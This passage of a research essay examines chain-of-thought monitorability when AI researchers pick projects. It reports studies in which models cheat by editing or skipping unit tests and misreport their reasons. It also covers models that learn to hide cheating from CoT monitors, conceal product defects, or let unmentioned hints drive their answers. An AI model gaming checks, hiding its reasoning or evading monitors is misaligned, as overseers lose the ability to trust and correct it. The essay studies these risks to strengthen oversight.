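The size of the jump is a reason to doubt that ordinary progress explains all of it. The people who made the independent estimate had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast when models would pass 7 minutes without written reasoning, and their median forecast was 2028. Astra was probably well past 7 minutes within five months. But such forecasts go wrong for many reasons, and whatever Astra gained from having seen the problems before would make the jump look bigger than it was.

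In November, OpenAI published a study of what drives the two measures. It found that no-CoT capability rises with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, meaning better next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. This conflicts with the March result, where reinforcement learning reduced controllability, so the kind of training may matter more than the amount. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. The Russian business site Инк reports that in some tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors.

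So architecture is one cause of silent reasoning, and the disagreement is about how much it contributes. The answer affects what form the monitorability tax would take. Developers can reject a design and accept a less efficient model, but rejecting lower perplexity would mean giving up most of what makes new models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexity on the company's main test set as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 now, and treats this number as the best summary of progress in pretraining. If falling perplexity is also what lets models reason silently, then keeping the reasoning in the text means giving up more with every generation, even for a developer that never changes the architecture.

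### Is picking a project a long chain of reasoning?

None of these tests asks a model to choose a research direction, so applying their results to that choice is a matter of inference.

Planning project D, the study of whether the order of training examples affects a model's behavior much later, would surely take written reasoning, because it involves a long chain of dependent steps. The AI researcher has to decide which behavior to measure before choosing the examples, and choose the examples before working out what to compare them with. If the first pilot run fails, everything after it changes. An AI researcher working on this for weeks would leave a great deal of text.

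Picking D could take a much shorter chain of steps. The AI researcher reads four descriptions, forms an impression of how promising each one is, and picks the best. It can form the four impressions in parallel, and comparing them takes only a few steps. The working-memory argument doesn't imply that a judgment has to be written down because it is important or took a lot of experience to learn.

Training on outcomes would probably shorten the chain of thought further. An AI researcher might at first have to reason its way to the conclusion that a certain kind of study tends to succeed. After hundreds of thousands of graded picks, it could recognize such a study immediately, much as a strong chess player sees a good move before working out why it is good. The knowledge would then be in the model's weights, and the model would no longer need to write it out. The shrinking CoTs that Guan and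 colleagues saw on easier tasks are consistent with this, although nobody was training those models to choose projects.

The no-CoT figures don't settle whether choosing a research direction requires written-out reasoning. They come from competition problems, which have definite answers and which a model can practice on in huge numbers. A person can easily read four summaries and pick one in 40 minutes, but a model that can solve 40-minute maths problems without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily judge research directions as well as a person could in that time. More worryingly, a reader commenting on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* pointed out that even four minutes of planning is enough for a person to form an intention, and that a model working on a long task can do this any number of times.

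### Seeing the options but not why one won

Even when an AI researcher deliberates in writing, the text may show what it considered but not what decided its choice. Suppose it rates two projects out of 10 in its trace. Project A gets 8 for importance and 5 for chance of success, while project D gets 5 and 8. If importance counts for 60% and chance of success for 40%, A wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If the weights are reversed, D wins by the same margin. The trace contains all four ratings and the sentence "D looks strongest", but it may not contain the weights, because the model can apply them within a single pass through its layers. The model can produce the ratings the same way, so a reviewer who asks why D got an 8 for chance of success might find no reasoning for it in the trace.

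Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a monitor can work only if the CoT carries some information about the output, but that this is not enough. In the four-project example, if each project is equally likely to win, the reviewer starts with two bits of uncertainty about the choice, and "D looks strongest" removes both. The trace may still carry no information about whether D won because it is a good project or because its measure of success would be easy to inflate.

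Experiments with hints show the same gap. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed their choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Both models are old, but the task is closer to choosing a project than most, since the model chooses among a few options and the experimenters want to know what decided its choice.

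Leaving out the hint doesn't always make the rest of the reasoning false. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. Similarly, a preference for measures that are easy to inflate might show up as unusual enthusiasm for project D's "clear metric". One trace like that would mean little, but a reviewer who read a hundred of them might see a pattern.

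Reading more of the trace can also make a monitor worse at catching violations. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra at work and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. When it could read the full CoT as well as the actions, it missed 51%. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give a reason or the number of records, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. Perhaps the reasoning gave the monitor a plausible explanation for actions it would otherwise have questioned. A monitor judging the choice of a project would have even less evidence to weigh against such an explanation, because choosing D is permissible.

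### Don't big decisions take a lot of writing?

Someone who wants to rely on traces could reply that no sensible AI researcher would commit a month of computing time based on four summaries. It would read the literature, estimate costs, run small pilots and argue with itself or with other AI researchers. The decision would come after tens of thousands of written words.

The working-memory argument has considerable support. Longer thinking tends to be easier to monitor, as OpenAI found, and models' control over their reasoning weakens as it gets longer. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but AISI found that they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In long projects, text also carries information between sessions, which the working-memory argument doesn't mention. In the mini-paper system of Chen and colleagues,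 nothing the AI researcher worked out in its activations survives to the next session unless it wrote it in the memory file. If its reason for preferring D builds on last week's results, that reason has to pass through its notes.

An AI researcher's taste doesn't have to appear in its written reasoning, because taste is in the weights, which are the same in every session. It could like a research direction from the start of every session without ever writing down why. Its tens of thousands of words of reasoning could then be an honest and thorough investigation of a project it had already settled on. Human researchers also investigate projects they have already settled on.

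A lot of research also involves no big decision. An AI researcher follows up one odd result instead of another, drops a baseline that looks uninteresting, then tries the next variation. After 200 such choices it has a research direction without ever having decided on one. Each choice may have been simple enough to make quickly, without writing out any reasoning.

Overseers could require a model to deliberate at length before committing a lot of computing time. This would produce more text and perhaps better decisions, but the working-memory argument applies only to text the model needs in order to do the task. Text written to satisfy a rule might be useful for other reasons, but there isn't the same assurance that it shows the model's reasoning.

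### Experiments that would settle it

The most direct experiment would be to show an AI researcher, say, 500 pairs of proposals for projects that people later carried out, and have it pick the better one in each pair, once with no written reasoning and once with up to 20,000 tokens of it. The projects' results would have to be newer than the model's training data, or it might remember them. If it picked correctly 70% of the time without writing and 71% with, the difference could easily be chance, and the writing would be helping little. If accuracy rose from 70% to 85%, at least some choices would need the writing. Pairs of short proposals would probably underestimate that need, so the experiment should also include decisions that come after weeks of work.

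A less demanding experiment is to cut the AI researcher's reasoning short. If it already picks D in 95 out of 100 runs when it has to answer after a tenth of its usual reasoning, the other nine-tenths rarely change the outcome. Korbak and colleagues suggest a related check for CoTs in general, which is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Here that could mean reversing the trace's conclusion about whether D fits the budget. An AI researcher that still picks D was probably not relying on that conclusion.

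Those experiments test whether the text matters to the choice. To find out whether it reveals the reason, researchers would have to change something about the project. Suppose they write two versions of project D that differ only in how easy its measure of success is to inflate. The AI researcher picks D in 60% of runs when the measure is easy to inflate and in 30% when it isn't, so at least half of its picks in the first version depend on the weak measure. If only a tenth of the traces for all the picks in that version mention the weakness, then at least four-fifths of the traces where it decided the choice leave it out. Researchers could run this experiment without waiting to see how project D turns out.

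## How much accuracy do models lose when they must give reasons for research predictions?

In the most direct comparison, a model trained to predict which of two research ideas worked better scored 77.1% when it learned to output only its pick and 71.35% when it learned to write its reasons first. The handful of studies that train models to make such predictions are the nearest evidence on how explaining affects an AI researcher's choice of projects. Nobody seems to have trained one AI researcher to explain its choices and another only to choose, and then compared how their projects turned out.

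Accuracy appears to drop by about six points when models must give reasons, but much of that drop probably has other causes. On one other test, the model that gave reasons did better.

### Teaching a model which ideas worked

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, since settings may differ between papers. A language model described each method without its results, and the researchers labeled each pair with the method that won on more benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one method from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

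Models often favor whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues showed each pair twice, in both orders, and gave credit only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first idea would score 0%. A model that picked the same idea whichever order they appeared in, but was right only by chance, would score 50%. The other two studies that trained models on pairs use the same rule, so their scores measure consistency as well as accuracy.

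Before training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.4%. After training on the labels alone, it scored 77.0%. Wen and colleagues then tried to teach it to reason by having it write several chains of thought for each training pair, discarding those that ended in the wrong pick, and training it on one of the rest. It scored 48.0% when they chose the chain at random and 47.8% when a model chose it, both slightly below its score before training.

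The 29-point gap is a poor estimate of the monitorability tax because the reasoning was bad to begin with. A model that is close to guessing picks the right idea about half the time, whatever reasons it writes. Discarding the wrong picks therefore leaves many worthless arguments that happened to reach the right answer, and GPT-4.1 learned to imitate them. Wen and colleagues suspect much the same.

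They also asked 25 human experts to predict the winners of 45 pairs and to write a rationale each time. Five experts judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of the 45, about what guessing would achieve, while the trained system was right on 29. The experts always wrote reasons, so this doesn't measure whether giving reasons lowers people's accuracy either.

The trained system gives no reasons, and Wen and colleagues call it a black box. To look for shortcuts, they had a model propose how the winning picks might differ from the losing ones. They then tested the system on pairs where each of 289 such patterns pointed to the wrong idea, and its accuracy fell below 62% for 34 of them. It did noticeably worse, for instance, when the less specialized idea was the winner. An overseer can learn something about what drives a model's picks this way without asking the model to write anything,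 but only about the patterns the overseer tests.

### One model, with and without reasons

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report the 77.1% and 71.35% accuracies in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of methods from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked published methods by benchmark score, and kept 869 pairs for testing. The methods in each pair were scored on the same benchmark, usually in language processing, and their scores differ by about one, two or three standard deviations. The descriptions of the methods leave out names, dates and results.

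The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 20.1% before training. For the label-only version, Mule and colleagues trained it to output a 0 or a 1 for each pair, which raised its score to 77.1%. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting.

The version that gives reasons took two stages:

1. The model imitated written arguments for 170 pairs. These came from papers that explained why one method had beaten the other, and a language model rewrote each explanation as step-by-step reasoning with no mention of the results. After this stage the model scored only 37.5%.
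2. It then practiced on the remaining pairs by reinforcement learning. It wrote some reasoning and a pick, gained 3 points for a right answer or lost 3 for a wrong one, and could gain or lose up to 1 more for following the format. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the reasoning was any good. This brought the score to 71.35%.

A second version began with arguments that GPT-5 wrote for 1,369 pairs where it had picked correctly, and ended at 68.93% accuracy. Mule and colleagues inspected the output of both versions and found the reasoning coherent.

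The human researchers who wrote the 170 explanations already knew which method had won. So the model learned its style of argument from explanations of known results, but had to use it to make predictions.

### Where do the six points come from?

The gap amounts to 50 of the 869 pairs. A large part of it arises because the model that gave reasons changed its pick more often when the order of the ideas changed. It chose the same idea in both orders for 88.1% of pairs, compared with 94.4% for the label-only model. When the models kept to one idea, they were right almost equally often, 80.9% of the time with reasons and 81.7% with labels only, though these percentages aren't strictly comparable because they cover somewhat different pairs. If a model gets half credit for each pair where it changed its pick, since it was right in one of the two orders, the scores become 77.3% with reasons and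 79.9% with labels only, and the gap shrinks to less than three points.

Overseers might recover some of the lost accuracy by running the model several times in each order and taking the majority answer. Part of the monitorability tax would then be the extra computation.

Another part of the gap has to do with the methods' dates. In the training data, the newer method won 57% of the time and the older one 18%, with the rest from the same year. The label-only model scored 84.9% when the newer method was the winner and 69.7% when the older one was, so it had evidently learned to recognize newer methods from their descriptions. Mule and colleagues rightly defend this as a real fact about scientific progress, but it doesn't help an AI researcher choose among projects A, B, C and D, which are all new. On the 202 test pairs where both methods came from the same year, the label-only model scored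 65.4% and the model with reasons 64.9%, a difference of one pair. The sample is small, but it is the part of the test most like choosing what to do next.

The training methods also differ. The label-only model was trained directly on the right answers, while the model that gives reasons learned by trial and error. A fair comparison needs a model that learned by trial and error but writes no reasoning, and Mule and colleagues got one by accident. One version, which skipped the imitation stage, stopped writing reasoning after about 23,000 training steps. It scored 72.73%, only 1.4 points above the version with coherent reasoning. It isn't a perfect control, because it wrote reasoning for most of its training, but its score suggests that the training method accounts for most of the six-point gap.

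These explanations overlap, so their effects can't be added together. Mule and colleagues also report only one score per version, and a second training run could easily change any of these scores by a point or two.

### The order changes on new questions

Mule and colleagues ran the same models on two more sets of questions without retraining them. One has 705 pairs with results from 2024 or later, drawn from fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The other has 1,750 pairs that they obtained from Wen and colleagues. The table gives the scores in percent.

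| How Qwen3-8B was trained | What it writes before its pick | Original test | Other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Nothing | 77.10 | 45.67 | 63.43 |
| Reasons from papers, then reward | Coherent reasoning | 71.35 | 48.37 | 61.83 |
| Reasons from GPT-5, then reward | Coherent reasoning | 68.93 | 41.10 | 56.46 |
| Reward only | Almost nothing, after its reasoning collapsed | 72.73 | 45.96 | 65.94 |
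| Reasons from papers, then a different reward method | Short, superficial reasons | 71.35 | 49.08 | 67.49 |

The model that learned from papers' explanations scored 2.7 points higher than the label-only model in other fields and 1.6 points lower on the pairs from Wen and colleagues. The model that learned from GPT-5's reasons scored 4.6 to 8.2 points lower than the label-only model in every comparison. The monitorability tax in these experiments therefore ranged from slightly negative to about eight points, and depended a good deal on whose reasoning the model started from.

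Mule and colleagues take the results in other fields as a sign that reinforcement learning makes a model's judgment more robust. They may be right, but the results aren't evidence that reasoning makes it more robust. The model in the last row scored best on both new sets, although its reasons had become superficial. On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, the model that had stopped reasoning came second. Someone who read only the accuracy figures might conclude that the "reasoning" models generalize best, without noticing that the top scorers had mostly stopped reasoning.

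All five versions also score well below the 77% that the label-trained GPT-4.1 achieved on Wen and colleagues' test set. This larger model gives no reasons, but its lead over the small models that do is better evidence about the effects of size and training data than about the effect of giving reasons.

### How the reasoning collapsed

The collapse in the fourth row happened quickly. The model's responses grew very long and its reward dropped sharply. Then the responses shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format markers and the answer, and the reward recovered. Mule and colleagues tried penalizing responses shorter than 600 characters and keeping the model closer to its original behavior. The model then repeated the same three or four sentences before each answer.

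The last row shows a slower decline. This model began with the same 170 explanations, but a different variant of reinforcement learning gradually shortened its reasoning. It often justified a pick by calling one idea more recent, even though neither description had a date. That is a nearly useless argument for the idea, though it may have described the model's habits fairly accurately, since this model, like most of the others, did lean towards newer methods.

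In both cases the reward recovered or held up as the reasoning disappeared. A reward for correct picks encourages a model to reason only so far as reasoning improves the picks, and here it apparently didn't improve them much. That fits the suspicion that picking between two short descriptions doesn't take a long chain of dependent steps. The loss of reasoning here differs from the obfuscation that worries developers, because the model had no monitor to evade and no misbehavior to hide.

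The collapse isn't inevitable. Tong and colleagues also rewarded their citation judge only for correct picks, but their published samples from the finished model run to several paragraphs of organized argument. Their training settings may explain the difference. They penalized the model for drifting from the original model's way of writing, with a weight of 0.03, while Mule and colleagues used 0.00001. They also updated the model on batches of 128 examples, while Mule and colleagues used a batch size of 1, which makes the training signal much noisier. Nobody has varied these settings to find out which matters.

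Tong and colleagues also didn't train a version of their judge that only outputs a label, so we don't know whether it would have been more or less accurate without giving reasons. Its 82.7% accuracy does show that a model can write long reasons and still predict citations well.

### A right pick with a wrong reason

Mule and colleagues include an example to show their coherent model reasoning successfully. The task is to train an image classifier when some training images are mislabeled. Idea A trains two neural networks side by side, each learning from the images that the other picks as likely to be correctly labeled. Idea B trains a single network on all the images and uses a formula to correct for how often each kind of mislabeling occurs.

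The model correctly picks idea A, but its main reason, that A can learn from all the data while B "only learns from the clean data", is backwards. Idea A starts with all the images but discards more and more of the suspicious ones, while idea B keeps them all. A reviewer who compared the rationale with the two descriptions would catch the mistake and might then reject a good pick, while a reviewer who only checked whether the rationale sounded sensible would accept the pick.

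One example can't show how common this is. Nobody tested whether the stated reasons produced the picks in any version, and there are a couple of signs that other things did. The coherent model scored 77.4% when the winning idea had the longer description and only 64.7% when it had the shorter one. For the label-only model, the difference was under three points and could have been chance. So the model that explained itself was also more swayed by length, which it would be unlikely to give as a reason. Mule and colleagues suspect that basing rewards only on whether answers were right reinforced this bias.

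The model also changed its pick in 103 of the 869 pairs, or about one in eight, when the two ideas swapped places. In each of these pairs, it first argued for one idea and then for the other. Some of these switches may be due to randomness in how models generate text. Either way, the merits of the ideas did not determine which one the model argued for in these pairs.

Tong and colleagues' citation judge has the same weakness. In one of their examples, a 4-billion-parameter version compares a benchmark paper with an overview of YOLOv11, a popular system for detecting objects in images. It produces a long argument that the popular system will attract more citations, which is correct, but when the order of the papers is reversed, it picks the benchmark. The 30-billion-parameter version wrongly picks the benchmark in both orders. The reasons it gives are reasonable, since the benchmark came out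 earlier and overviews usually get fewer citations than new methods. Tong and colleagues remark that a plausible explanation can support the wrong choice.

Yet their samples also show that reasons can be useful. Asked about a 2018 software library for 3D data, the judge writes that people have already cited it more than 10,000 times. The judge is using information from after publication, so a reader of the trace would learn that accuracy on old papers overstates its ability to predict. The accuracy figure alone would not reveal this. (Training also helps with new papers, raising the larger judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from after the base model's release.) In another sample, the judge picks Google's Gemini 2.5 report over a paper on extracting information from text, partly because of Google's "brand power". Overseers who want important research, and not just famous research,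 would want to know that the judge uses this criterion.

### Bigger models do better with more reasoning

An 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to reason usefully about research. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested much stronger models that had no special training for the task. AI models proposed and implemented changes to existing solutions for eight machine learning competitions. Some changes were meant to improve the score and others to worsen it. Five models had to predict the new score from the idea, the old code and the planned changes to the code. Dropping failures left 269 ideas to analyze.

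The measure of success is R², the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual results account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the results, and 1 means the predictions follow the results perfectly apart from scale. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It barely changed R² for two weaker open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

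Bansal and colleagues show how to convert R² into the value of a choice. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks first will on average deliver √R² of the gain from the best idea available. For Opus 5.5, that is 59% at the lowest setting (√0.35) and 70% at the highest (√0.49). A developer who stopped this model from thinking at length would therefore lose about a sixth of the benefit of its choices.

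The untrained models that Mule and colleagues tested loosely fit this pattern. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.65% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.10% at its highest, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1, another 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when it was asked to reason first. Results from small models therefore don't reliably predict how reasoning affects large ones.

But the lowest reasoning setting isn't the same as no reasoning, and the gain was clearly above zero only for GPT-6 Astra, though Opus 5.5 came close. More importantly, none of these frontier models had been trained on thousands of past outcomes. Training on outcome labels alone, with no written reasoning, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%. Such training may give a strong model an intuition that written reasoning can't improve on, as it seems to have done for the small models. Or a strong model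 might do better with both outcome training and written reasoning than with either alone. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for a frontier model.

In these tests, the model wrote out its reasoning to improve its own prediction. The figures don't include the further accuracy lost when that reasoning must also persuade a reviewer.

### Is project D like a method on a leaderboard?

An AI researcher usually has more than two options. Mule and colleagues also used their models to rank all the ideas on a leaderboard by comparing them in pairs. The label-only model put the true winner first on 44.8% of the leaderboards from the original test, and the model with coherent reasons did so on 42.9%. This 1.9-point gap is smaller than the six-point gap, though the rankings leave out comparisons where a model changed its answer. The model whose reasoning had collapsed put the true winner first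 on 51.4%.

Even so, ideas on a leaderboard are all scored on the same task, whereas projects A, B, C and D have different aims. For project D, the study of training order, even a clear "no" might be a valuable result. Predicting which of two classifiers will score higher therefore doesn't show that a model can judge which of two questions is worth asking. Citation counts come a little closer to measuring that, but they also depend on fame, as the judge's traces show.

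The monitorability tax on choosing research directions could be larger than these figures suggest. The technical merits of a method are fairly easy to write about, and even a small model can learn the style from the thousands of papers that do so. Much less text explains why one question was worth a year of work and another wasn't, and much of it comes from people whose question turned out well. If a model learns to recognize good questions from outcomes, it may have few examples of how to explain that judgment.

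## What happens to explanations that are rewarded?

Small models trained only to pick winning ideas tended to stop giving reasons or give superficial ones. The strongest argument in the chain-of-thought debate is that a model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to hide what it is doing. That argument also applies to the obvious fix here, which is to reward good reasons as well as good picks.

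An approval gate seems likely to create the same problem, because an AI researcher gets computing time when its rationale persuades a reviewer, whether or not the rationale gives its real reasons. How far the warning applies depends on why reasoning text is informative and on what overseers do with the reviewer's verdict.

### Why a model would write down a plan to cheat

Baker and colleagues explain that a model may announce it is about to cheat because each word it writes makes some continuations more likely than others. Once a coding agent has written "let me try to skip some of the unit tests", code that skips the tests is a more natural continuation than an honest fix.

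Suppose an agent skips the tests in 60% of the runs where it writes that sentence and in 5% of the others. If skipping the tests earns full reward and nobody grades the reasoning, training makes the sentence more common because it leads to reward. OpenAI adds that this kind of training teaches a model to treat its reasoning as a private space where it can think anything without punishment.

If training also penalizes the sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem honestly, or it can learn to skip the tests without writing the sentence, which raises the 5%. On a problem it can't solve honestly, only the second option earns any reward.

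### What OpenAI found in March 2025

The first half of the experiment took place during a real training run. The agent, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, had to add features to code repositories so that their unit tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was the monitor. Reading the agent's reasoning raised the monitor's detection rate for the two widespread cheats from 60% to 95%. Most of the gain came from the cheat that ended the program early, for which detection rose from 40% to 93%. For the cheat that skipped tests, it rose from 80% to 97%.

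Baker and colleagues could calculate these percentages because both cheats left a telltale string in the code. The monitor also flagged an unknown share of the rarer cheats that each worked on only one problem, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution.

For the second half, the researchers made it possible for a less advanced agent to edit the unit tests but told it not to, so that they could count how often it cheated. When they rewarded it only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more. It was also open about this in its reasoning, and by halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case.

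They then trained an agent that had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The agent produced more honest solutions at first, but then it learned to hide its cheating, and the share of cheats that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In one trace, the agent considers a few fixes, plans to double-check certain functions, and then changes a test so that it passes trivially.

Even so, this agent cheated less overall than the one that had never trained against the monitor, and it solved more problems honestly throughout training. A developer who cared only about the number of cheats might therefore choose to train against the monitor. But without the trap, the agent would have seemed to the researchers to have stopped cheating.

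The experiment also made cheating easy to hide. The monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, so the agent could rewrite a test without disguising the edit, and rewriting a test takes little thought. Cheats that need long planning may be harder to carry out without writing about them.

Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor as a filter rather than as a training signal. The monitor rejected suspicious solutions, and the agent could try again, up to 32 times. With the agent that had never trained against the monitor, the first accepted solution was rarely a cheat, but midway through training this agent often failed to produce anything acceptable in 32 attempts. With the agent that had trained against the monitor, the filter made almost no difference, because the agent had already learned to pass it.

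Overseers can use an approval gate only to reject weak proposals, or they can also train the AI researcher on which proposals passed. The experiment suggests that only rejecting proposals is much safer. Some risk remains because any filter favors proposals whose problems it can't detect, and an AI researcher that can resubmit 32 times has 32 chances to produce one.

### Which rewards do the damage

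After March 2025, some experiments found that models hid their reasoning under pressure, while others found that they didn't. One explanation, from 2026, is that the result depends on whether the reward for the reasoning text conflicts with the reward for the output. They conflict when the model can't describe the thinking that earns the output reward without losing the reward for its reasoning text. For example, if a model has to cheat to pass the tests and the monitor penalizes any mention of cheating, the model can earn both rewards only by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning text.

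Many rewards for a model's reasoning don't conflict with the reward for its answer. A model that has to reason in capital letters can still write that it is going to cheat. DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language was probably harmless for the same reason. Some rewards help, such as one for sound steps in a proof, because writing sound steps makes a correct answer more likely.

Experiments on two tasks, one about backdoors in code and one about tracking coin flips, supported this explanation. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Even a length penalty could conflict. On the coin-flip task, it pushed models into abbreviations that a monitor could no longer interpret with confidence. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, because models have a strong tendency to write down their working. That may be why no hiding appeared in some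 earlier experiments.

By this test, rewarding persuasive rationales is harmless when reviewers would accept the real reason for a project. It does harm when the AI researcher likes project D because its measure of success is easy to inflate, or when the researcher has no reason it can put into words. Reviewers most need an accurate rationale in those two cases.

### Pressure that spreads to the reasoning

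Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't fully protect it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, researchers trained models against monitors that saw only the output, and the models still learned to hide their reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start producing safe-looking reasoning too. Training can also reinforce safe-looking reasoning because it makes a safe-looking output more likely. The researchers found two ways to reduce the problem, which improved monitorability with no loss of performance in two of three settings, according to their summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*.

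A penalty for drifting from the original model's behavior may also affect explanations, even though it has nothing to do with monitoring. UK AISI told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these weaknesses, but the models learned to do so anyway. The model's reasoning matched its cheating in the run without the penalty but not in the run with it. Two runs are thin evidence, but a similar penalty may have kept the citation judge of Tong and colleagues writing full paragraphs, so such a penalty may preserve the appearance of reasoning without keeping it honest.

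An AI researcher writes its trace and then its proposal, so rewarding the proposal could affect the trace in both of these ways. An approval gate might then make the trace, which is the better source of evidence, less reliable along with the proposal. Nobody seems to have tested this with research proposals.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

Developers also break the rule without meaning to. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the AI graders that scored the model's work could read its reasoning. A similar mistake at Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI discovered its own case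 only after building a system to search past training runs for such errors.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The company also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability.

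Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for those measurements to detect. The grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs. If the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked them down, 15 runs in a million would be affected. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Training includes so many runs that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

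OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these tests involved more graded samples than any released model had received, and the properties the researchers tracked hardly changed. But some properties probably change faster than others, and rare admissions may be among the easiest to lose. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed something of this kind.

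Even in that scenario, the reasoning would probably still reveal a plan to do damage, but early evidence of what the model wants would disappear. This is a bigger loss for overseers judging the choice of a project, because choosing project D does no damage in itself and they are looking for the motive.

### Rewarding reasoning without a monitor

In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed deliberately rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows. The method uses no monitor, and it recovered some of the monitorability that a model had lost when it learned to reason briefly.

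For each problem, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The method calculates how likely each output is after each chain. Suppose there are four chains, and one output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the chain's reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, divided by the length of the output. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, because reading the chain doesn't help a monitor predict the output any better than it could from the prompt alone.

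The method also caps the rewards of the most informative chains, so that training mostly pushes the model to improve the least informative ones. It penalizes the model for changing which output follows a given chain, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a small coding model that had learned to hide its cheating. At first, it cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheats while wrongly flagging 3.9% of the honest solutions. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the honest solutions. They also tested a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. Its rate of denying the defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials the monitor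 caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

Cheating fell surprisingly far, given that the reward has nothing to do with cheating. A model can become more informative by writing more openly about the same behavior, or by switching to different behavior that it already knows how to reason about in plain words. The coding model mostly switched, which explains the drop in cheating. That was welcome here, but an AI researcher given the same training might drop project D for a project that is easier to write about, and the overseers would lose a good project that nobody had rejected.

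The method also seems badly suited to a choice among a few projects. A model that writes "D looks strongest" would earn nearly the full reward without giving any reasons, because that sentence makes the choice of D almost certain. The training might encourage real reasons if the output were longer, such as a complete project plan. The recovery tests used models that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, so it isn't clear how well the method works on hidden reasoning that arises on its own in stronger models.

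### Ideas that looked better than they were

No one seems to have run an experiment that trains an AI researcher on whether its rationales win approval, but there is evidence on whether the proposals reviewers like are the ones that work.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas about how to prompt language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea and writing a short paper. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas as proposals, and other experts scored the finished projects. Neither group knew which ideas came from AI. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

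| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

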